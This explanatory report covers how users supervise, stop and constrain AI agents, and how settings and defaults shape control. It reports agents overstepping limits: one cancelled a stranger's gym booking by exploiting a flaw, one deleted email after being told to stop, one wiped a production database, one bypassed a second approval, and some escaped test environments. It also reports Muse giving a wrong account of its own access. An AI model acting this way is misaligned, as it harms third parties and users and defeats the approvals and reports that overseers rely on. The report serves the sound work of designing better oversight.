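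| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention: the user can see the failure but has no chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to regain control fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
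| No effective repair: nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Boundary violation was the most common of the 12 modes, but the 38% figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without incident. The counts also depend on what journalists found worth reporting. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the two columns partly compare older products with newer ones. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts.

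The collection also leaves out oversteps that did no harm, so it would not include Emily's deleted promotions. Over a third of the oversteps in AuthorizationBench were in tasks where overstepping was harmless, and most of these would probably not appear in public records.

### Does the model or the set-up matter more?

Wang and colleagues argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. For example, if Operator had only been able to report what it found, the journalist would have received a list of eggs for sale.

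Their incidents illustrate this argument but can't be used to test it, because no two involve the same model doing the same task under different arrangements. Wang and colleagues call for experiments that vary only the arrangement. The harness comparisons in *Overeager Coding Agents* and AuthorizationBench come closer to this, though their results differ on how much the harness matters.

They also warn that giving an agent less autonomy may only change the form of its failures, since all 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. But a single incident is enough for a mode to count as occurring at a level, so less autonomy could still make a failure much rarer.

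Some of the cases do show particular controls failing. A coding agent running in Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, which is too fast for a stop button to be much use. At Amazon, two people normally had to approve a change to live systems, but the company's Kiro agent bypassed the second approval because it inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug to fix. The agent then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A rule that software enforces can also fail if the agent acts with the authority of someone the rule exempts.

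### A stranger's place on a waitlist

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew who found booking gym classes a chore. He gave the job to OpenClaw, open-source agent software that he ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

Andrew asked for a place in a popular class, and the agent booked one. It also found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, as a test, it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third.

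Reports disagree about when the agent removed the other customer. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says it did so before Andrew asked about the waitlist. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) say it did so after he asked.

If the removal came before Andrew's request, the agent acted without anyone asking it to. If it came afterwards, Andrew bears some of the blame, the security researcher Florian Roth argues in The Next Web's report, because he asked to be first when no legitimate feature could put him there. But by The Next Web's account, Andrew asked whether it was possible, and the agent could have answered without doing it, just as Operator could have answered the question about eggs. Whatever Andrew asked, he had no right to give away someone else's place on the list.

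Andrew told the agent to put the other customer back, but it couldn't. The customer would have to rejoin at the end of the list. Gym staff might have been able to restore the customer's place, but apparently nobody contacted the customer. Andrew then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw. The agent showed him the draft and sent the email only after he agreed, though it had not asked him before removing the other customer from the list.

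An approval step before any change to another person's booking would have prevented this, as would booking software that refused the change. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency that advises on cyber security, published a notice recommending that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when these may affect other users (ASD, 2026). The agency also recommends restricting agents to low-risk tasks, but that might not have helped Andrew, because booking a gym class looks low-risk.

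TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes another response, a standing rule that its writer now adds to the end of every request. The rule tells the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user, not to exploit flaws or alter anyone else's booking, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The rule is good because the user doesn't have to foresee the particular flaw. The part about irreversible actions would be harder to follow than the rest, because an agent may not know beforehand which actions are irreversible. Andrew's agent seems to have found out that it couldn't restore the place only when it tried. The writer accepts that one sentence won't solve the wider problem.

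The limits a user sets could also matter in court. The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC that liability might fall on the user, the agent software's designer, the model's developer or the booking system's operator. Which of them is liable would depend partly on what the user had authorised.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and, unlike Andrew, told it to check with her before acting. It started deleting messages without confirmation and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop.

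IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the director's post of 23 February. She couldn't use her phone to stop an AI agent, so she ran to the computer it was running on. According to Wang and colleagues, she ended the process there. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again.

It is unclear how much she lost. Wang and colleagues say the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached the computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, an entry in one of the collections they used, reports only that the agent tried to delete them.

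Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that her inbox was too large. When an agent's record of its work outgrows the amount of text the model can process, the software shortens the record, a step called context compaction. Yue thinks her instruction to confirm disappeared during this step. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

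If Yue is right, the agent didn't follow her instruction because the instruction was no longer in the model's context, not because the agent weighed it against the goal and decided to ignore it. Training the model to be more obedient therefore wouldn't have helped. Compaction is most likely in long jobs with a lot of material, which are often the jobs where an agent can do the most damage. The TechRadar writer's rule could be lost in the same way, because it is also just text in a request.

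Yue's two controls, a runtime approval and an override, were sensible, but both depended on the agent reading and following a message. She needed software that would block every deletion until she approved it, regardless of what remained in the model's context, and a stop command that worked from her phone. She also knew which program to shut down, but many users wouldn't. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent. In one case, police entered a man's flat to unplug an Alexa that was playing loud music at 2 a.m.

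### Approving less and interrupting more

Incident reports contain little about sessions in which a user corrected an agent in time, but records of ordinary use can help. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

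Automatic approval could rise because users trust the agent more, are tired of prompts, or have found another way to supervise it. Anthropic favours the last explanation. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and have little reason to interrupt, while those who have switched off the prompts have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions fits this explanation better than it fits simple fatigue or blind trust, which should both make people interrupt less. But it doesn't rule them out. An agent that runs without prompts probably does more in each turn, which gives even a less attentive user more to interrupt. A tired user might also switch off the prompts and step in only when something visibly breaks. And people who dislike working this way may stop using the product before they become experienced, which would change the averages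 even if nobody changed their habits.

Researchers would need to know what users missed to separate the explanations. If experienced users catch as many unwanted actions by watching as new users catch at the prompts, they have changed how they supervise. If they catch fewer, they are supervising less, though the time they save may make that a reasonable trade.

One of the older incidents in the taxonomy shows that supervision can lapse while a system appears to work well. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months, and had posted videos praising it, died in 2016 when the car drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the journey, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. Without the wheel data, no one could have told from a log showing no interventions whether he was inattentive or was paying attention and had nothing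 to correct. Agent software usually has no equivalent of the wheel sensor.

Watching an agent closely doesn't work for every user or every action. Ravi can stop his agent when he sees it rewriting a whole module and restore the old version. Emily wants to choose which emails to delete, but by the time she interrupts a deletion, the agent has already chosen. The PocketOS agent acted too quickly for anyone watching to react.

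### What the records leave out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that Claude models had escaped test environments three times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that he is sceptical of how AI companies present such incidents because they have an interest in hyping what their systems can do. The security expert Bruce Schneier finds publicity a less believable explanation now that similar behaviour has appeared in other tests.

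Schneier is probably right that the behaviour is real, since several organisations have reported it. But these agents were working on cybersecurity tests, so the reports don't show how often an agent sorting someone's email will overstep. A single well-documented incident is more useful for learning how a control fails. Yue's case, for example, gives designers a reason to check that an instruction survives compaction, even if the problem is rare.

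Incident collections could be more informative if they recorded more about the interaction. Wang and colleagues point out that neither of their two collections records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. With these details, researchers could compare incidents in which an approval step failed with incidents that had no approval step, but they still couldn't work out how many incidents approval steps had prevented.

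Usage logs include uneventful sessions, so they do provide a denominator for calculating rates. But they record only what the user did, not what she wanted. She may interrupt because the agent broke a rule, because she changed her mind, or because she had to leave. She may approve an action after considering it or by reflex, and a session may have no interruptions because nobody was watching. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of users, soon after a session, to mark the actions they hadn't wanted, as Yan's participants did at the end of their simulated day.

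Without that question, Emily's case would be very hard to notice. Her log would contain a request and a finished list, with no interruption, and no journalist would have reported the case because she lost nothing important.

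## Making the options easy to find and understand

Emily could have kept control over deletions with a standing rule such as "ask before deleting anything", if her email agent offered one and she knew about it. Even in a product with many settings, an option can help her only if she knows it exists, can reach it, understands what it does and can see that it worked.

Suppose 1,000 users of an email agent want it to ask before deleting anything, and the developer has added a setting for this. The shares below are invented.

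| Stage | Share who get this far from the stage before | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| Want the agent to ask first | | 1,000 |
| Notice the setting | 40% | 400 |
| Understand it | 50% | 200 |
| Get the effect they intended | 60% | 120 |

Noticing the setting here means both knowing about it and reaching it. Of the 1,000 people the setting was meant for, only 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 120 benefit, so 88% do not.

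Low use of a setting doesn't show that few people want it. Suppose 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 users want a setting, but only 200 of them understand it and switch it on. Usage is then 2%, the same as if only 200 people had wanted the setting and all of them had found and understood it. A developer who treats usage as a measure of demand might therefore remove a setting that 1,000 people want. To estimate demand, the developer could show a random sample of users the setting with a clear explanation and count how many switch it on.

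Advertising the setting isn't always the best fix, either. A banner that raised the share of users who notice it from 40% to 80% would double the number who benefit, from 120 to 240. It would also double the number who understand the setting but for whom it has no effect, from 80 to 160. Those people may be worse off than if they had never found the setting, because they expect the agent to ask, so they stop checking.

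### What "Always" allowed

Muse is a consumer agent from Meta that can browse websites, send messages and negotiate for its user. In September 2026, a YouTuber named Matt Robb let it sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. It accepted an offer, gave the buyer his address and arranged an evening pickup, all without telling him.

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and nobody came down. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 he left and gave Robb a negative rating. NDTV Profit reports that Robb had listed the keyboard for CA$15, while a later Mint article describes a $600 offer and mentions an error in how the price was displayed.

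Robb first said that he had approved neither the deal nor the release of his address. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that, after going through the records with Meta's team, he added that Muse had asked for permission to message buyers and he had chosen "Allow Always" instead of allowing it once. Muse could then keep sending messages from a template, which included a pickup address that Robb had entered himself. He had still expected it to ask him before it accepted a particular offer.

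Robb easily found the option because Muse showed it to him, but he misunderstood what it did. Marketplace sellers use messages to accept offers, reveal their addresses and arrange meetings. Software can treat all these messages as one type of action, but to a seller, confirming that a keyboard is still available is very different from agreeing to sell it. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action.

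The choice between "once" and "always" made clear how long the permission would last but not, at least to Robb, what it covered. The permission could have covered only routine answers, or also agreeing a price, fixing a time and sending his address to anyone who made an offer. A concrete sentence such as "Muse will accept offers and send buyers your address without asking you again" would have helped.

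Meta first said that Muse usually asks for permission, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. After its review, the company said it had found no breach of the privacy controls and, by Robb's account, promised to explain the permission more clearly. Meta may well be right about the controls, but a permission can work as designed and still fail a user who reasonably thought it meant something else.

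Robb also told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it said it would. This rule is more precise than the original permission, but it is also easier to lose if it exists only as an instruction to the model.

A separate dispute about Muse is about whether users can tell that a setting has worked. The journalist Jason Aten said Muse had read his messages even though he had switched off Full Disk Access, the Mac setting Muse needs to do this. When he asked Muse how, it said it was syncing notifications from his device. In NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Meta replies that Muse can't read messages unless the user enables both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to the Messages app. Meta also says Muse's explanation was wrong.

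What happened on Aten's computer remains unclear, but if Meta is right, users can't reliably check what an agent can see by asking it. Bansal and colleagues argue that stating a preference isn't enough if the agent can misunderstand or ignore it, so users need a way to verify that the agent has understood. The best evidence about access to messages would be a log that the software writes without the model's help.

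### Beginners and their first agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) compared what companies promise with what newcomers manage to do. They sorted the advertised uses of 102 products into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and providing research or advice. Then they watched 31 people try an agent. The participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent of this kind.

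In an hour-long video call, each participant attempted two tasks while thinking aloud. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants used either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. Shome and colleagues found five barriers:

- *The agents didn't behave as people expected.* Operator asked a participant to "take over" so that they could sign in to a website. The participant thought it was handing back the job of making the slides.
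- *The agents presumed trust.* Some people didn't want to share passwords, and one distrusted a holiday plan because the agent hadn't asked what sort of room they wanted.
- *The agents didn't adapt to different ways of working.* Some people wanted to shape every slide, and others were happy to receive a finished set.
- *Communicating with the agents was hard work.* People struggled to put all their preferences into words, and then to read the long reports that came back.
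- *The agents were poor at judging their own progress.* Operator sometimes froze on a slide-making website without showing an error, and some people didn't realise that anything had failed.

Several of these problems concern control over the plan. Participants felt that their first prompt had to be perfect, because they didn't know what the agent would do with it or how to correct the agent later. Some entered only the first step of a task, intending to go one step at a time, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Shome and colleagues recommend letting users review and edit a plan before work starts, and pause, stop or roll back the work after that.

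Adding such controls might not be enough. Manus displayed a message inviting people to send further instructions while it worked, but some participants missed it, and others feared that a new message would disrupt the agent's work or lose its progress. A plan can also be hard to judge. One participant was surprised that Manus built slides in HTML, the language of web pages. Even if a plan had mentioned HTML, someone who didn't know the term couldn't have told whether the slides would be easy to edit.

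Some people wanted the agent to show only the finished product, while others wanted progress updates so they could supervise. Both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as routine ones. Showing everyone more or less detail would please only some users, so Shome and colleagues suggest highlighting the main steps and hiding routine ones until the user asks for them.

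The participants still liked the agents. Average scores on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100 ranged from 69.8 to 90.6 across the combinations of task and agent, although 14 of the 31 participants had at least one technical failure. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that people understand the agents' controls. The researchers also chose easy tasks and tested only two products, one of which has since become part of ChatGPT Agent. They expect some of the difficulties to fade with experience, but they expect people will still need to supervise, intervene and recover from mistakes.

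### When people never choose

Anyone who doesn't find an option gets the default, and older research suggests that the default often determines the outcome. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed.

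The choice was hypothetical, and changing the default took only a click. Even so, the third group's answers suggest that most people were willing to donate, far more than the opt-in figure indicated. A low opt-in rate for an agent's approval setting could be similarly misleading.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies of defaults. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people who end up with an option from 35% to 65%. Effects varied widely but tended to be larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt they already had what it gave them.

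These studies mostly concern one-off choices, whereas an agent's default applies repeatedly. Yan found that people who have to pick a rule mostly pick "ask", but a developer can't infer from this how many would change a default of "allow". If a developer made something like Claude Code's auto mode the default, high use wouldn't show that users had wanted another model to approve actions for them.

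ChatGPT is a larger example. Before August 2025, users could pick from a menu of models, some of which reasoned at length before answering. Choosing a model is a choice of method, since it changes which tool answers the same question. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it replaced the menu for most people with a router, software that selected either a fast model or a slower reasoning model for each message.

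The router gave reasoning models to many people who had never selected one. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Some of these people presumably wanted better answers but hadn't known which model to pick. But the figures measure only what the router chose, and some people may have preferred a quick reply.

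Other users were angry at losing models they knew, particularly GPT-4o. The router also broke on launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose "Fast" or "Thinking" themselves or leave the decision to the router with "Auto".

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models. They got the fast model unless they chose otherwise, so the default had changed twice in about four months. A user who hadn't followed the news could easily have assumed that the answers differed because of her own questions.

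OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT is so large that 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. If the percentage is of everyone who used ChatGPT, the total includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. OpenAI may have had good reasons to retire the model, but the figure doesn't show how many people would have chosen it if it had been easy to select.

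### Buttons that do less than people expect

YouTube's feedback buttons are easy to find but may not have the effect people want. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested them in *Does This Button Work?* (2022) with about 22,700 volunteers who installed a browser extension.

The extension added a "stop recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones across the groups.

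| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective option prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. This is stronger evidence than users' complaints because participants were randomly assigned to groups that should have differed only in the feedback YouTube received. But volunteers who install Mozilla's extension may watch different videos from other people.

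YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. If so, "Not interested" might work correctly by removing one video, and "Don't recommend channel" by removing one channel, while Mozilla counted similar videos from any channel as failures. The problem would then be that users misunderstand the controls. A user who clicks "Not interested" on a violent video probably wants to avoid similar videos too, and the button has no label explaining that YouTube may interpret her click more narrowly.

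Ravi could have the same problem if he rejects one of his agent's edits. A short confirmation could help, such as "I won't make this edit again, but I may still make others of this size."

YouTube added a more drastic control in August 2023. If a user has switched off her watch history and has little earlier history, YouTube stops recommending videos on the home page. The effect is obvious, but she also loses the recommendations she liked.

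### A legal duty to offer a choice

European Union law covers some of these steps for recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what people see on a platform. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to use plain language in their terms and conditions to explain the main criteria their systems use and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears.

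Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. "Very large" means having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The required control beside the feed is more useful than an explanation in the terms and conditions, because people who never read the terms may still come across the control.

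The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025 over the design of Facebook and Instagram. Both apps offered a feed without profiling but returned users to the profiled one when they visited another section or reopened the app. That October, an Amsterdam court found parts of this design unlawful. According to El Especialito's *Meta acepta cronologías sin algoritmos en Países Bajos*, the judge called it a "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they chose.

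Security.NL's *Meta verliest hoger beroep in zaak over profilerende tijdlijn Facebook en Instagram* covers the case through the appeal. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the apps keep users' choices, and the appeals court later extended the deadline to 31 December 2025. In March 2026, the appeals court upheld the order, found that Meta had made most but not all of the changes, and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million.

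The ruling applies only to users in the Netherlands. In CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, Meta says it is confident that it complies with the law and will contest the matter in full proceedings, since the earlier ones were preliminary. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that Meta had also taken the case to the highest court by August.

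Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the court order. Two months after many users had received the new controls, at least 4% still saw the old interface. Meta was also showing different versions to different groups, so when a tester couldn't find a control, it was hard to tell whether this was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. Bits of Freedom now thinks Meta appears to comply with everything the court ordered, and its assessment is fairly convincing because it was the organisation that sued Meta.

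The order covers both whether users can reach a choice and whether that choice lasts. Users who found and understood the other feed still lost it each time they reopened the app. An AI agent that lost a "never delete" rule after every update would cause the same problem, with worse consequences.

These rules cover feeds and other ranked content, not AI agents generally. They wouldn't have required Meta to let Robb approve each sale, or to put such a control beside his messages. Other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, may apply to what an agent does.

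### Design answers and their costs

When the system asks at the moment of choice, the user doesn't have to look for the option, and a real case makes the question easier to understand. But the user is usually trying to get something done, and answering "always" prevents further interruptions. Robb made his choice in this situation. A safer prompt would offer narrower permissions, such as "answer questions about the item, but ask me before agreeing to a price", although more choices would take longer to read.

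For some decisions, it may be better to ask the user every time. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026, it required a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user had connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). This removes doubt about what "always" means for spending, but someone who buys the same groceries every week has to keep approving them. Users who approve a purchase may also find it harder to blame the agent for a mistake, as Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) points out.

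Media Drum World also describes a British trial in which an agent bought pizzas under a mandate agreed with the customer's bank. The mandate capped spending per transaction and per month. Users can predict the effect of a cap more easily than that of a broad category. If the limit is £30, an order for £31 won't go through. But a cap doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong pizza within the limit.

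Showing the rule in force helps a user notice a misunderstanding before it matters. A line above Robb's Marketplace messages could have read "Muse is replying for you and can accept offers", with a link to change this. But the line takes up space, and people stop noticing text that is always on screen. It can also give false confidence if it describes an instruction the model might not follow, so the display should distinguish rules the software enforces from requests to the model.

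A single page for standing rules makes old decisions easier to review and cancel. Robb could have seen there that Muse still had permission to message buyers long after he had forgotten granting it, but he would have had to think of looking. A page that lists permissions for email, shopping, files and messages may also become so long that nobody reads it. The page works better if each prompt and each line showing a rule links to the relevant entry, so users don't have to search for it.

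Revealing detail gradually keeps the screen readable. An agent might report "Arranged a pickup for tonight" and show the individual messages only if the user taps the line. This suits both the people who wanted updates and those who felt overwhelmed by them. But the designer can hide the wrong details. If the summary had been "Replied to a buyer", with the address and price one tap away, Robb might have seen it without knowing he had sold the keyboard.

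Finally, the agent can mention an option when it becomes relevant. After receiving an offer, Muse could have said, "I can accept this now, or check with you before accepting any offer. Which would you like?" Robb wouldn't have needed to know that the setting existed or what Meta called it. This would especially help people who find it hard to put all their preferences into a first prompt.

Letting the agent suggest options would also give it, and its developer, influence over which options people hear about. A company might prefer its agent to suggest "always allow" more often than "always ask". The agent could also describe an option wrongly, or offer one that doesn't exist. So the software should supply the list of options and confirm any change, and the user should be able to turn the suggestions off.

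An agent that sells things should probably ask the user before making its first binding offer, display the user's answer where it is easy to see, and provide one page where the user can change it. The agent could handle routine questions without interrupting. A careful user would have to make one extra decision for each kind of commitment, but that seems a small burden compared with finding an unexpected buyer waiting outside.

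### Measuring whether people can use a control

Developers can test these designs by checking whether people can find a setting, predict its effect and reverse it.

To test whether people can find a setting, a researcher should give them a problem without naming the setting. For example, the task could be "Your agent agreed to sell something without asking you. Stop this from happening again." If the instruction were "turn on sale approvals", participants would know that the option exists, and the test would measure only whether they can reach it. The researcher can record how many succeed without help within two minutes, and where the others give up.

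To test whether people can predict what the agent will do, the researcher can ask them about several situations just after they choose an option. If someone picks "Allow Always", the situations might include a buyer who asks whether the keyboard works, one who offers half the price and one who wants the address. The researcher should compare the predictions with what the agent does in repeated trials, not with what its designers intended. If the agent accepts a low offer in half the trials, nobody can reliably predict how it will respond to one, and a clearer prompt won't help.

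Guessing can make the results look better than they are. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a share k of people know the right one, and the rest guess. The expected share of correct answers is

k + (1 − k)/2

If 75% answer correctly, k is 0.5, so only half the people asked understood the setting. Randomly assigning people to different wordings would show which wording helps most.

Shome and colleagues propose related measures for agents, including how often users have to intervene, how long it takes to recover from an error, how easy it is to edit a plan, and whether people can use undo. The number of interventions is more informative if researchers also have the agent make a mistake on purpose and count how many people notice and stop it.

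Researchers should also repeat the tests a few weeks later, when people have forgotten the original prompt, and include people who rarely change settings. Multiplying the success rates for each step gives an overall figure, like the 12% in the invented example, if each rate covers only the people who passed the previous step.

A test of whether users can reverse a permission should cover both the setting and the actions the agent has already taken under it. The researcher can ask participants to withdraw a permission, check that the agent no longer uses it, and then ask which of the agent's earlier actions they think they have undone. For example, if Robb withdrew Muse's permission to send messages, the buyer would still have his address.
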